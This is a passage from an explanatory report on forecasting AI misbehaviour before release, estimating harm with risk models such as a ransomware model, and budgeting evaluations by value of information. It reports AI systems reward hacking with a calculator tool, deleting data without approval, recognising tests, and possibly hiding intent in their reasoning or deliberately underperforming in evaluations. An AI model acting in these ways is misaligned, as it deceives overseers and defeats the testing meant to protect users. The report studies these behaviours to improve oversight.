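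The team filed its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before release. It then made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April, after release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. It later found and corrected two mistakes in the baselines, both of which had favoured the simulation. Each p-value is the chance of a result at least this favourable to the simulation if it were no better than the baseline.

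| Version of the forecasts | Better than reusing GPT-5.2's rates | Better than the difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | p = 0.64 | p = 0.13 |
| 20 April, before seeing outcomes | p = 0.20 | p = 0.006 |
| Final, after corrections | p = 0.66 | p = 0.047 |

The first hypothesis therefore has no support in any version. The second meets the usual 0.05 threshold in the final version, but the team doesn't call that confirmation because it made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. Only the forecasts in the first row were made before release, and they didn't clearly beat either baseline.

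Reusing the old rates is hard to beat because many behaviours hardly changed between releases. The simulation came closer in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine where it changed less. The overall result also depends heavily on common behaviours, since the scoring rule gives them more weight. Without the poor forecast for fabricated facts, the average score would have favoured the simulation.

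The simulation predicted the direction of changes better than the difficult prompts did. Over three releases, the team could compare the two in 13 cases where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right in 12 cases and the prompts in seven. Knowing the direction helps a developer decide what to investigate before launch, even if the forecast rate is wrong.

The third hypothesis was that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in more than about 0.003% of GPT-5.4's replies. A behaviour at that rate would appear about 20 times in 700,000 conversations. The audit found no new kind, which supports the hypothesis if, as the team assumed, the audit never misses a behaviour that appears at least ten times. The evidence for that assumption is weak. In a retrospective test, the audit would have discovered calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 before release,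 but that behaviour was relatively common.

### Separating the environment from the prompts

A forecast for GPT-5.4 can go wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real product, or because people talk to GPT-5.4 about different things than they did to GPT-5.2. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues ran another simulation after release, in which GPT-5.4 replayed conversations from its own deployment. The prompts were then right, so any remaining gap between simulated and real rates came from the environment (or from sampling error). Comparing GPT-5.4's simulated rates on the two sets of conversations isolated the effect of the prompts. The transfer factor is the product of the two effects:

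observed rate / forecast = (observed rate / rate on GPT-5.4's conversations) × (rate on GPT-5.4's conversations / rate on GPT-5.2's conversations)

The two ratios measure the effects of the environment and the prompts, respectively. These effects can partly or fully cancel. If the environment halves the measured rate and outdated prompts double it, the forecast will be right by accident.

The test environment caused most of the largest errors. If it had matched deployment perfectly, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21, so the environment alone must have made calculator hacking look at least eight times rarer than it was. The team suspects the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the simulated replies and the software behind the real product. The team says it has since fixed this.

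Sampling error can't explain why the forecast was so low. If the team replayed all of the roughly 200,000 conversations from GPT-5.2, a rate of 35.2 per 100,000 would have produced about 70 cases of calculator hacking, while the forecast rate of 1.7 per 100,000 would have produced about three. For this behaviour, finding the software difference helped more than any number of extra replays could have.

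A developer can look for such faults before a release by replaying conversations with the system already in use. The refund company could have its current agent redo last month's requests in the test environment and compare the failure rate with the recorded one. A large gap would mean that the environment needs work before the company trusts a forecast for the new version. A small gap would be less conclusive, since the new version may rely on tools that the current one rarely uses.

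Outdated prompts matter too, though less in this study. Failure rates often varied more from week to week within one deployment than between consecutive releases, so Williams and colleagues now think they should have sampled only the most recent conversations. Changes to the product's instructions during each deployment may account for some of that variation. As a harsher test, they replayed about 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, a surprisingly small increase for prompts two to three years old.

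Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that 95% of forecasts from WildChat conversations were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. But in the six categories most relevant to agents, including calculator hacking, errors were about 37 times as large as in the rest. A few extreme misses probably account for most of that difference. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, so WildChat offers few occasions to misuse a tool.

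### Simulating tools

An agent's next action depends on what its tools return, but a developer can't run an unreleased agent on live systems to find out what that would be. Williams and colleagues therefore used another language model to simulate the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 programming sessions in which OpenAI staff had used Codex, the company's coding agent. To make the responses realistic, they gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

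They measured realism by showing an AI judge a real session and a simulated one and asking which was real. The judge picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% with all of them, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. The judge and the simulator both used GPT-5.4, so they may have shared blind spots. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions, its rates of misbehaviour were close to the real ones, which is better evidence of realism.

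The replays also look less like tests to an AI system. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of simulated ChatGPT conversations as evaluations, almost the same share as of real ones. The team also measured how often its written reasoning mentioned being tested for alignment, or discussed how someone might be grading or overseeing it. Both rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. A reply in the online discussion of Williams and colleagues suggests that tool errors often make an AI system suspect a test, in real use as well as in simulation. If so, a simulation without working tools could underestimate how often the system suspects a test in real use.

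A later use of the method matched real sessions less closely. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation on 54,218 internal Codex tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, each replayed the same final step. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of tasks and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original sessions. Several AI systems had produced those sessions, so the gap may partly reflect differences between systems. The judge picked Astra's simulated session as the real one 42.6% of the time.

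The monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without approval, in 34 of Astra's tasks and 73 of Sol's, a reduction of 53%. Given sampling error alone, the true reduction in this simulation could plausibly be from 30% to 69%. Astra's greater awareness of being evaluated might have exaggerated the reduction, so OpenAI repeated the comparison on tasks where neither system showed such awareness and found a reduction of about 57%. Awareness is therefore less likely to explain the difference, although an AI system can recognise a test without mentioning it.

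### Failures outside the forecasts

Replay works only for failures common enough to appear in the sample. OpenAI puts the limit in its experiments at about one in 200,000 messages. A sample of a million would have about a 10% chance of including a failure that happens once in ten million conversations. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for this afterwards, but that requires knowing which conversations are risky. Applying tail extrapolation to replayed conversations could in principle forecast rarer failures, but the results on toxic WildChat messages suggest that it would often underestimate the risk.

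The comparison with real use could also miss failures, because the same AI grader labelled both the tests and the real use. If it missed the same share of failures in each, the transfer factor wouldn't change. Several categories also depend on the AI system's written reasoning to reveal its intent, so a system that hid its intent could look equally honest before and after release.

In the study, the largest forecast errors came from a test environment that didn't match deployment closely enough, and more replays wouldn't have corrected them. The study tracked 20 behaviours that occurred between 2 and 322 times per 100,000 replies in one company's chat product. The environment may not be the main problem elsewhere, since OpenAI had unusually good access to recent prompts and an outside evaluator usually has none. The team also didn't measure the resources needed for the improvements. The refund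 company has its own records and a narrower task, so it could estimate its own transfer factor by writing down a forecast for each update of its agent and comparing it with the failure rate a month later. After five or six updates, it would know roughly how far to trust the next forecast for common failures, but it would have learned little about a failure that happens once in a million requests.

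## Estimating harm: risk models and their uncertainties

Even if the refund company knew that its agent would fail 3,000 times in a million requests, it wouldn't know how much money the failures would lose. If a human reviewer catches 80% of them and each of the others loses $50, the damage is $30,000. Now suppose a fraud ring discovers that the agent gets half of all two-currency refunds wrong, and submits 2,000 extra requests of that kind worth $400 each. If the reviewer still catches 80% of the failures, the company loses another $80,000. The same agent now does nearly four times as much damage because of who is using it, what they are attempting and how much each failure loses.

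A capability score does not measure harm. An AI system that can write malicious software does no damage until someone uses that software against a target whose defences fail. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats capability scores as inputs to a risk model that should estimate the likelihood and severity of harm.

### Event trees and fault trees

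Nuclear engineers had a similar problem, because data on how often a pump fails don't show how often a reactor will release radiation. Jackson and colleagues trace the standard solution to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. The study was the first large-scale use of event trees and fault trees to estimate the probability of a catastrophe in a complex system.

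An event tree works forwards from a first event to its possible outcomes. In an example with invented numbers, a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, the emergency cooling then fails one time in 100, and the containment building then fails one time in ten. This sequence would release radiation about once in a million years. A fault tree works backwards from a failure, such as the loss of emergency cooling, to the combinations of faults that could cause it. An AND gate joins faults that must all occur to cause the failure, and an OR gate joins faults that can each cause it alone.

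Both methods require someone to list the possible failures in advance. That is easier for a reactor, whose components engineers understand well, than for an AI system that people can use for almost anything.

### A risk model for ransomware

SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, led two projects that adapt this approach to AI. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out the method, and Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply it to nine kinds of cyberattack. For each kind,

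expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

The modellers first choose the scenarios. The method paper counts 560 possible combinations of attacker, target and type of attack, far too many to model in detail. The cyber study covers nine scenarios, ranging from amateurs sending fraudulent emails to state agencies stealing secrets.

They then split each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics. In the scenario they studied most closely, a criminal group of about ten people breaks into a company with 75 to 250 employees through a flaw in a public web application. The group steals and encrypts the company's data and demands a ransom.

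Next, they estimate each input for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help. The table shows some of these estimates.

| Input | Low (5th percentile) | Most likely | High (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups making this kind of attack | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Chance of getting in | 25% | 60% | 90% |
| Chance of running malicious code | 20% | 50% | 90% |
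| Chance of gaining administrator rights | 25% | 70% | 90% |
| Chance of spreading to other machines | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Chance of encrypting the data | 60% | 80% | 90% |

Four further steps each have a most likely value of 85% or 90%. Multiplying all the most likely values gives 2,000 attempts a year, of which about 6%, or 128, succeed technically. If the inputs are independent and roughly log-normal, the high end of a 90% range for successful attacks is about a hundred times the low end, even without accounting for the damage or the effect of AI.

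To account for AI, the modellers ask experts to connect benchmark scores to the model's inputs. The benchmarks are Cybench, a set of 40 hacking-competition puzzles, and BountyBench, which contains 40 real software vulnerabilities. For each of five increasingly difficult tasks from each benchmark, an expert imagines an AI system that can reliably solve that task and nothing harder, then estimates how likely attackers with access to the system would be to succeed at a given step, or how many attacks they would attempt. Each estimate includes the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and the expert's confidence that the true value lies in that range. The experts answer alone, discuss their reasons as a group, and then answer again.

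Finally, a computer simulation combines the estimates. It picks an expert at random, draws one value for each input from that expert's ranges, multiplies the values and repeats the process many times. Using one expert's answers at a time preserves some of the correlation between inputs, since an expert who is pessimistic about one may be pessimistic about others. The resulting distribution describes uncertainty about the average yearly damage but leaves out random variation from year to year.

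### How much the estimates varied

The modellers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Because each expert had to make about 50 estimates in two rounds, they covered only the ransomware scenario. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities, which can't exceed 100%. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the benchmark tasks got harder.

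A few very high values raised the experts' average estimate of the damage with AI above the range containing the middle half of the simulated values. When a distribution is this lopsided, a decision based on the average can differ greatly from one based on the median.

Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average. The correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 across the nine experts, with a mean of 0.38, so some may have been overconfident. This test can't show who was right, because the whole group could be wrong.

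For the other eight scenarios, the team replaced the human experts with a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, playing five invented specialists. On the ransomware scenario, where a comparison was possible, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average. Its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower, and in some cases the experts' estimate of the increase in total damage was more than ten times the model's. Results for the eight scenarios therefore depend heavily on a model whose estimates differed from the experts' on quantities, the inputs the experts found hardest to estimate.

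The substituted language model also introduced an error. In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems available in October 2025 increased the expected damage, but in two they appeared to reduce it. The language model's stated reason was that unreliable tools would slow skilled attackers down. But it also tended to give narrow, symmetric ranges where the original ones were wide and lopsided. If a range of 1 to 40 groups with a most likely value of 10 is replaced by a symmetric range around 10, the average drops from well above 10 to 10, which can lower the estimated damage even though the best guess stays the same.

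The study also found that the four factors in the formula contributed similar amounts to the uncertainty in the total. Even knowing exactly how AI affects an attacker's chance of success would therefore leave a wide range of possible damage.

### What more testing can and cannot settle

Running more tests on the AI system would reduce only some of these uncertainties.

| Uncertainty | Would more tests of the AI system help? | Other ways to reduce it |
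|---|---|---|
| Whether the system can carry out a step | Yes, if the tests resemble the step | More realistic tasks, such as simulated networks |
| How much it helps a human attacker | Only indirectly | Uplift studies, which compare people working with and without AI |
| How many attackers there are and how often they try | No | Incident reports and threat intelligence |
| How much a successful attack costs | No | Incident data, with a separate model of extreme losses |
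| How defenders respond | Very little | A model that includes defenders |
| Which kinds of attack are missing | Rarely | A structured search for scenarios |

The choice of test matters even in the first row. The cyber study had no suitable benchmark for deceiving people, so its experts had to infer an AI system's skill at writing fraudulent emails from its skill at solving the hacking puzzles in Cybench. A good test of persuasion would probably improve those estimates more than any number of extra Cybench runs.

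Uplift studies come closest to measuring the inputs to a risk model, but they are expensive and soon out of date. Nobody can realistically run one on an elite state agency attacking its real targets. As real attackers adopt AI, it will also become harder to find a comparison group among them that doesn't use it. Incident data are incomplete too, because attackers rarely reveal their failures, victims often hide their losses, and the databases that track software vulnerabilities don't usually record whether AI played a part. Jackson and colleagues think risk modelling relies heavily on expert judgement partly because evaluations don't measure the inputs it requires.

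Risk models need to treat extreme losses separately because experts tend to think about typical cases. Suppose 999 attacks in 1,000 cost $100,000 each and the other costs $1 billion. The average is about $1.1 million, and more than 90% of it comes from that one attack. An expert who pictures a typical attack could estimate its cost correctly and still underestimate the average by a factor of 11. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates risks of this kind.

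### Steps that succeed or fail together

Suppose an attack has five steps, and nobody knows whether a new AI system is strong enough to help with them. If it is, attackers have a 90% chance of success at each step, and if it isn't, they have a 10% chance. With a strong system, the whole attack succeeds 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the time, and with a weak one it almost never does. If the two cases are equally likely, the overall probability of success is therefore about 30%. Averaging the two cases at each step gives 50%, and multiplying the five averages gives 0.5⁵, or about 3%, which is too low by a factor of more than nine.

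Treating routes as independent instead overstates the risk when attackers need only one of several routes to work. With two routes and the same assumptions, the chance that at least one works is 59%, but assuming independence gives 75%.

The ransomware model partly avoids this problem, because the experts estimate each step for a stated benchmark level and assume that the previous step succeeded. In the five-step example, success at the first step is evidence that the AI system is strong, so the chance of success at the second should rise from 50% to 82%. By the fifth step it should be about 90%, and multiplying the five probabilities gives the right answer. An expert who considered only the latest success would stay at 82% for every later step and get a total of about 23%.

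The model also omits the likely tendency of easier attacks to attract more attackers, which would raise the expected damage. It assumes that the benchmark results are accurate. If an AI system deliberately underperformed in testing, or the evaluators failed to bring out its full ability, the estimates for many steps in every scenario would all be too low. Murray and colleagues expect that this possibility would outweigh any other input if they included it.

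Ignoring a link between two inputs can also exaggerate the uncertainty. To estimate how often ransomware groups attack, the modellers divided a recorded three or four successes per person per year by an assumed success rate of 10%, which gave about 35 attempts. If the real success rate were 5%, the same record would imply about 70 attempts. The number of successes is therefore better known than either the number of attempts or the success rate, and a simulation that draws those two inputs separately will overstate its uncertainty.

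*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance, concludes that most current models assume their inputs are independent. This is rarely justified, since a system that is good at writing malware is probably good at hiding it too. However, modelling every link takes a lot of work because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of inputs, from ten pairs for five inputs to 45 for ten. In *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025), the analyst chooses a rule for how the stages of a process depend on one another. An analyst with little data could run the simulation under both weak and strong dependence to see whether the difference would change a decision.

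A second proposal, by Jackson and others, focuses on these links. It uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which variables affect which others. The ransomware model is also a Bayesian network, but it mostly follows one attack step by step. Jackson's network represents the wider system, including defences, and estimates the probability that an AI-enabled cyber threat crosses a threshold for action, such as pausing a deployment or ordering an audit. It can therefore show how better defences would offset a more capable AI system, an effect the ransomware model leaves out.

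This flexibility requires many more estimates. A yes-or-no variable with ten yes-or-no causes can need 1,024 probabilities, and experts would have to supply many of them. A standard Bayesian network also can't contain loops, so it doesn't directly represent attackers and defenders responding to each other. The step-by-step model is easier to fill in and criticise, but the network is better for judging whether the overall danger exceeds a threshold.

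### Scenarios that nobody listed

A risk model gives a probability of zero to anything it leaves out. Probabilistic models can include a "leak" term for unknown causes, but Murray and colleagues set theirs to zero for simplicity. Participants at the workshop thought many current methods therefore produce lower bounds on risk. A lower bound can show that a danger is unacceptable, but not that an AI system is safe.

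The nine cyber scenarios are also a selective sample. The modellers preferred attacks with a historical record, so the sample may miss new dangers, such as an AI agent using self-spreading software to attack driverless cars. They consider this acceptable for a forecast of about 12 months. They also excluded attacks where they expected AI to make little difference, so the finding that AI increased damage in seven of the nine scenarios doesn't mean that it increases damage in most kinds of cyberattack.

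Few organisations search for missing scenarios in a disciplined way. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that most don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their AI systems. One method, which Anna Katariina Wisakanto and others adapted from nuclear and aerospace practice, starts by classifying the AI system's capabilities, its knowledge, what its surroundings allow it to do, and the parts of society it could affect. Assessors consider how each item could lead to harm, including through incompetence, and how the items might combine. They trace paths forwards from the system and backwards from the harm.

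The refund company could work forwards from the agent's ability to issue refunds, read order histories and email customers. It might then find that the agent could send one customer's address to another, a harm that no count of wrong refunds would include. The company could also start from a loss of $1 million and ask what would have to happen first, which might reveal the fraud ring. Neither approach guarantees a complete list, and Murray and colleagues warn that Wisakanto's method can produce an overwhelming number of scenarios.

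### The charge of invented precision

A sceptic could object that these models assign numbers to guesses and then calculate with them, which makes the guesses look like measurements. The ransomware model provides some evidence for this. The team estimated how many attacks a group attempts each year in three ways. A calculation of the group's working time gave 150, the record of past successes gave 350, and an assumption about how many ransoms would keep the group motivated gave 400. The team chose 200. It set the low end at 75 partly because that rate "feels like a plausible lower bound".

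Murray and colleagues ran an experiment meant to show that expert review catches bad estimates. They changed three of the 12 probabilities in a model, rewrote the reasons to match, and warned a cybersecurity expert that some values might be false. The expert objected to all three changes. But for the step of running malicious code, where the team had raised its estimate from 50% to 85%, the expert suggested 60%, which was still above the original. The reasons given for 50% and for 85% also cited the same statistic, that 6% of one security company's alerts concerned suspicious scripts, so that statistic does little to determine the estimate.

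Participants at the workshop doubted that the data justify complex risk models, which may give a false sense of accuracy while depending heavily on poorly supported assumptions. Risk models are also hard to validate because the catastrophes they describe haven't happened, and the models are built to help prevent them. Using language models as experts to estimate the risk adds a circularity, since they are the same kind of system as those that create it.

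The modellers agree with much of this, and advise against using their exact figures to make decisions. But they argue that people who refuse to give numbers are still guessing, and that their guesses are hidden. Two experts can agree that AI will "significantly" increase cybercrime while one expects a 20% rise and the other a tenfold rise. Once they write down numbers for each step, they can find out where they disagree, and later evidence can prove one of them wrong. For example, the ransomware model predicts substantially more attacks per group once AI systems can solve all of BountyBench, and security companies should be able to see such an increase.

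The reply is strongest when people use the model to compare ways to reduce one kind of risk. Because the formula multiplies its inputs, halving the chance of success halves the expected damage whether there are four criminal groups or 40, as long as that number stays the same. Two experts whose estimates of total damage differ tenfold can therefore agree on which defence would reduce it most. Their disagreement matters when they compare different kinds of attack or check the total against a fixed limit, because the number of groups affects both results.

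### What the EU Code and California's law require

Regulators have started to ask for risk modelling without saying how to do it. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which supports the EU's AI Act, includes a risk-modelling measure for providers of the most advanced models. Jackson and colleagues explain that signatories are expected to both model and estimate systemic risks, using "state of the art" methods. The Code doesn't define those methods, and researchers don't agree on what they are.

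California's Senate Bill 53 requires developers of frontier AI models to define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, and to publish risk assessments and plans for reducing the risk. A risk counts as catastrophic if it could plausibly contribute to an event that causes more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. This definition specifies the size of the harm but sets no numerical limit on its probability. To estimate the probability of damage exceeding $1 billion, a developer needs to know the number of attackers, the damage from each attack and the likelihood of rare disasters. The developer would learn little about any of these from further tests of the AI system.

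## Using the value of information to set an evaluation budget

The refund company needs to know whether the harm from its agent would outweigh the benefit of releasing it, not exactly how much harm the agent would do. A study is therefore worth paying for only if it might change the decision to release. The value of information is the expected improvement in a decision from learning something before making it. Because this value is measured in money, the company can compare it directly with the cost of a test or a modelling study.

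### A release decision

Suppose handling a million tasks would bring the company $1.5 million before any losses, and each serious failure, such as sending one customer's records to another, costs $10,000. The company thinks the agent's failure rate in tests is either 1 in 100,000 (probability 80%) or 1 in 10,000 (20%). The transfer factor from tests to deployment is either 1 (70%) or 20 (30%). A factor of 20 is about as bad as the worst of OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4. The two unknowns, assumed to be independent, give four possibilities.

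| Failure rate in tests | Transfer factor | Probability | Expected failures | Net result of release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 56% | 10 | +$1.4 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 14% | 100 | +$0.5 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 20 | 24% | 200 | −$0.5 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 20 | 6% | 2,000 | −$18.5 million |

The probability-weighted average of these results is −$376,000. Without more information, the company should therefore hold the agent back and earn nothing. Release would probably turn out well, but the 6% chance of 2,000 failures outweighs the other possible results.

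If the company could learn which row was true before deciding, it would release the agent in the first two rows and hold it back in the others. On average this would earn 0.56 × $1.4 million + 0.14 × $0.5 million, or $854,000. The gain over deciding now is the expected value of perfect information (EVPI). If NB(a, θ) is the net benefit of action a when the unknowns have the values θ, then

EVPI = E[max_a NB(a, θ)] − max_a E[NB(a, θ)]

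In the first term, the company learns θ and then picks the best action. In the second, it has to pick one action for all values of θ.

The table uses expected numbers of failures because no study can reduce the chance variation around them. Straub, Betz and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support*, suggest averaging over such variation before calculating the value of information. Averaging gives the right answer here because the loss is proportional to the number of failures.

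Most studies address only one unknown. The expected value of partial perfect information (EVPPI) is the gain from learning one unknown, φ, exactly while the others stay uncertain:

EVPPI(φ) = E[max_a E[NB(a, θ) | φ]] − max_a E[NB(a, θ)]

To value learning the failure rate in tests, the calculation uses the average transfer factor, 6.7. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, release would cause 67 failures and gain the company $0.83 million. At 1 in 10,000, it would cause 670 failures and lose $5.2 million, so the company would not release. Learning the rate is therefore worth 0.8 × $0.83 million, or $664,000.

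At the average test failure rate of 2.8 in 100,000, releasing the agent would gain $1.22 million if the transfer factor is 1 and lose $4.1 million if it is 20. The probability that the factor is 1 is 0.7, so learning the factor is worth 0.7 × $1.22 million, or $854,000. This is as much as learning both the factor and the test failure rate, because the company should release the agent if the factor is 1 and hold it back if the factor is 20, whichever failure rate is right. Once the company knows the factor, further testing is therefore worth nothing, even though the failure rate is still uncertain tenfold. If the company learned the failure rate first, learning the transfer factor would still be worth another $190,000 on average.

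### Uncertainty that cannot change the decision

If releasing the agent would bring in $25 million instead of $1.5 million, the company should release it in all four rows. The expected loss would still be uncertain, from $0.1 million to $20 million, but no study would be worth paying for because no result would change the company's decision. *Calculating the Expected Value of Sample Information in Practice* (2019) gives the same condition for medical research, where new data have value if they change which treatment is best.

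Straub and colleagues describe a real decision of this kind, in which Switzerland had to choose among three sites for storing nuclear waste underground, partly by estimating the chance that erosion would expose the waste within a million years. Some unknowns might change that chance a great deal without changing which site was best, while others with a smaller effect might change the choice. Measures such as the share of variance an input explains would rank the unknowns with the larger effect higher, even though the decision depends on the ones that could change the choice of site.

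By the same principle, testing can be more valuable than modelling. Suppose release brings only $0.5 million and the transfer factor is either 1 or 2, with the same probabilities as before.

| | Original decision | Changed decision |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit of release | $1.5 million | $0.5 million |
| Possible transfer factors | 1 or 20 | 1 or 2 |
| Average result of release | −$376,000 | +$136,000 |
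| Best action without a study | Hold back | Release |
| Value of learning the failure rate in tests | $664,000 | $160,000 |
| Value of learning the transfer factor | $854,000 | $18,000 |
| Value of learning both | $854,000 | $160,000 |

In the changed decision, the company breaks even at 50 failures. A test failure rate of 1 in 100,000 means 10 or 20 failures, depending on the transfer factor, and a rate of 1 in 10,000 means 100 or 200. The failure rate alone now determines the right decision, so testing is worth up to $160,000 and modelling no more than $18,000.

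### What a finite study is worth

These figures are upper bounds, because real studies leave some uncertainty. The expected value of sample information (EVSI) is the value of a particular study with a particular size:

EVSI = E[max_a E[NB(a, θ) | data]] − max_a E[NB(a, θ)]

The company calculates the value of information by listing the results that the study might produce, working out what it would do after each one, and averaging the outcomes. The table shows this calculation for the original decision, assuming that each task costs $1 if the company can replay past requests with known answers, or $26 if it has to write, check and run the task.

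| New test tasks | Value of the test | Value minus cost at $1 a task | Value minus cost at $26 a task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $0 | −$1,000 | −$26,000 |
| 10,000 | $218,000 | +$208,000 | −$42,000 |
| 50,000 | $562,000 | +$512,000 | −$738,000 |
| 100,000 | $641,000 | +$541,000 | −$1,959,000 |

A thousand tests are worth nothing here, because the company wouldn't release the agent even if all of them came back clean. It would need about 5,000 clean tests to do that. The value of testing never exceeds about $23 a task, so at $26 a task no number of tests pays for itself.

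If the company instead already plans to release, the same 1,000 tests are worth about $12,000, because a single failure would stop the release. A small test can therefore help catch a bad release even when it is far too small to justify releasing.

The company can value an imperfect modelling study in the same way. Suppose the company replays real requests to estimate the transfer factor, and the study is equally likely to identify the right factor whether it is 1 or 20. In the original decision, this study is worth $646,000 if it is right 90% of the time and $437,000 if it is right 80% of the time. Below about 59% it is worth nothing, because the company would hold back regardless of what the study found.

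The cost of a study depends on how much of the work only has to be done once. The median run in AISI's test of GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, but the simulated network took five months to build. Assuming three engineers worked on it at $200,000 a year each (AISI hasn't published the staffing), the network cost about $250,000 to build, the same as about 1,500 runs. More runs may be cheap for an evaluator who already has a realistic environment, but one who has to build it may spend most of the budget before getting the first result.

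### Putting a price on a better model

The release decision was easy to analyse because a single number, the transfer factor, represented everything that might be wrong with the assessment model. In *When is a model good enough?*, Strong and Oakley (2014) offer a way to value improvements to a more complicated model. They developed it for health economics, where analysts predict the costs and benefits of treatments but usually can't compare those predictions with observed outcomes.

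One method divides the model into parts whose outputs someone could in principle check against reality. If a part would not give the right output even with the right inputs, the analyst adds an internal discrepancy term for the possible error and gives it a probability distribution. *Overcoming structural uncertainty in computer models* (2014), a summary of the research, advises making these distributions wide, because the judgements behind them will be crude. The value of learning all the discrepancy terms exactly is an upper bound on the expected value of improving the model.

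Strong (2012), in *Managing Structural Uncertainty in Health Economic Decision Models*, tried this on an old model of HIV treatment that compared the drug zidovudine alone with zidovudine plus lamivudine. In the model, patients could move between four states (two stages of infection, AIDS, and death) once a year for 20 years. The model predicted that the combination would cost about £11,750 for each extra year of life. Strong valued a year of life at £12,000 to make the decision close, then considered three ways the model might be wrong. The table shows the value of information per patient.

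| Possible flaw in the model | Value of learning the discrepancy | Value of learning the treatment's effect | Value of learning the costs of care |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chance of death rises over time | £8 | £193 | £202 |
| The combination's effect fades | £110 | £65 | £65 |
| A patient's earlier states affect the next one | £699 | £165 | £168 |

If the simple model's only flaw was ignoring that the chance of death rises with time, it was good enough, and the money would be better spent on data about treatment and costs. A better model could be worth far more than such data if patients' histories mattered. At £30,000 for a year of life, the combination treatment was so clearly worthwhile that learning any of the inputs or discrepancies had negligible value.

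The values also depend on how wrong the analyst thinks the model might be. For the last row, Strong allowed for a wide range of errors, which probably accounts for much of the £699. An analyst who exaggerates the possible error can make almost any modelling project look worthwhile.

Strong's other case study, of a programme to encourage exercise, suggests that rough judgements may still be enough to find the weak part of a model. It used 48 discrepancy terms, each with a standard deviation equal to 5% of the quantity it corrected. The most important terms all concerned the proportions of people in each state of health. Doubling or halving the assumed errors for different groups of terms, in 81 combinations, produced much the same pattern.

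Strong then improved that part of the model to account for people gradually giving up exercise. The estimated net benefit fell from £247 to £71 a person, and the range of plausible values narrowed by more than half. But the probability that the programme was worth its cost also fell, from 66% to 59%. The new version relied on uncertain estimates of how many people keep exercising from one year to the next. A better model often adds unknowns like these, which is why the value of learning the discrepancies is only an upper bound on the value of improving the model.

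The refund company could use separate discrepancy terms for its grader, its mix of test tasks and its estimate of how many wrong refunds a reviewer catches. It could then see which of these errors might change the release decision and spend its modelling budget on that one.

### How engineers divide a budget

Engineers have a similar choice between collecting data and improving the computer models they use to predict how a structure or device will behave. *Resource Allocation for Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction* (Mullins, 2014) weighs the cost of each against its value, because both inadequate data and approximate models make predictions uncertain. The dissertation covers how to choose between more and less detailed models, how to select tests by their effect on the final prediction, and how much to spend in total given the risk.

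*Optimal Test Selection for Prediction Uncertainty Reduction*, a related paper by Mullins, Mahadevan and Urbina, applies the part on tests to a microelectromechanical device, a tiny machine with moving parts. It divides a fixed budget between calibration tests, which estimate a model's parameters, and validation tests, which check the model against reality. For the refund company, running more tasks to estimate the failure rate would be calibration, and comparing test results with real use would be validation. A 2013 poster by Urbina, Mullins and colleagues on an earlier version of the work, *Optimal Selection of Calibration and Validation Test Samples under Uncertainty*, listed as next steps decisions about improving the model and about how much analysis is enough.

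Validation tests can show that a model is wrong, but someone still has to decide whether to fix it. *Resource Allocation Framework* (Hegenderfer, 2012) presents a way to choose between running more experiments and improving the physics in a model. In this framework, more experiments make the estimated gap between model and reality settle at a stable level, while better physics lowers that level. The size of the gap and how quickly it settles determine the next step. Hegenderfer reports that using the framework reduced uncertainty and bias in case studies of two programs that predict how metals deform. But the framework is based only on how well a model predicts, so it could recommend improvements that wouldn't change any decision.

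Even a choice between two kinds of test can depend on the model. Anderson-Cook (2010), in *Resource Allocation*, describes a $10,000 budget that would buy either 50 tests of a whole system at $200 each or 200 tests of each of its five components at $10 each. The method is to simulate the results of each plan, analyse them, and pick the plan that reduces uncertainty most. If the components' reliabilities multiply to give the system's, the cheap component tests can be very informative. But a system of five working components can still fail if the connections between them are faulty. Anderson-Cook therefore suggests adding a discrepancy term to the model, which can be estimated only with both kinds of test. An evaluator who tests an agent's tools separately has the same problem, because the agent may misuse tools that work.

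### A budgeting procedure

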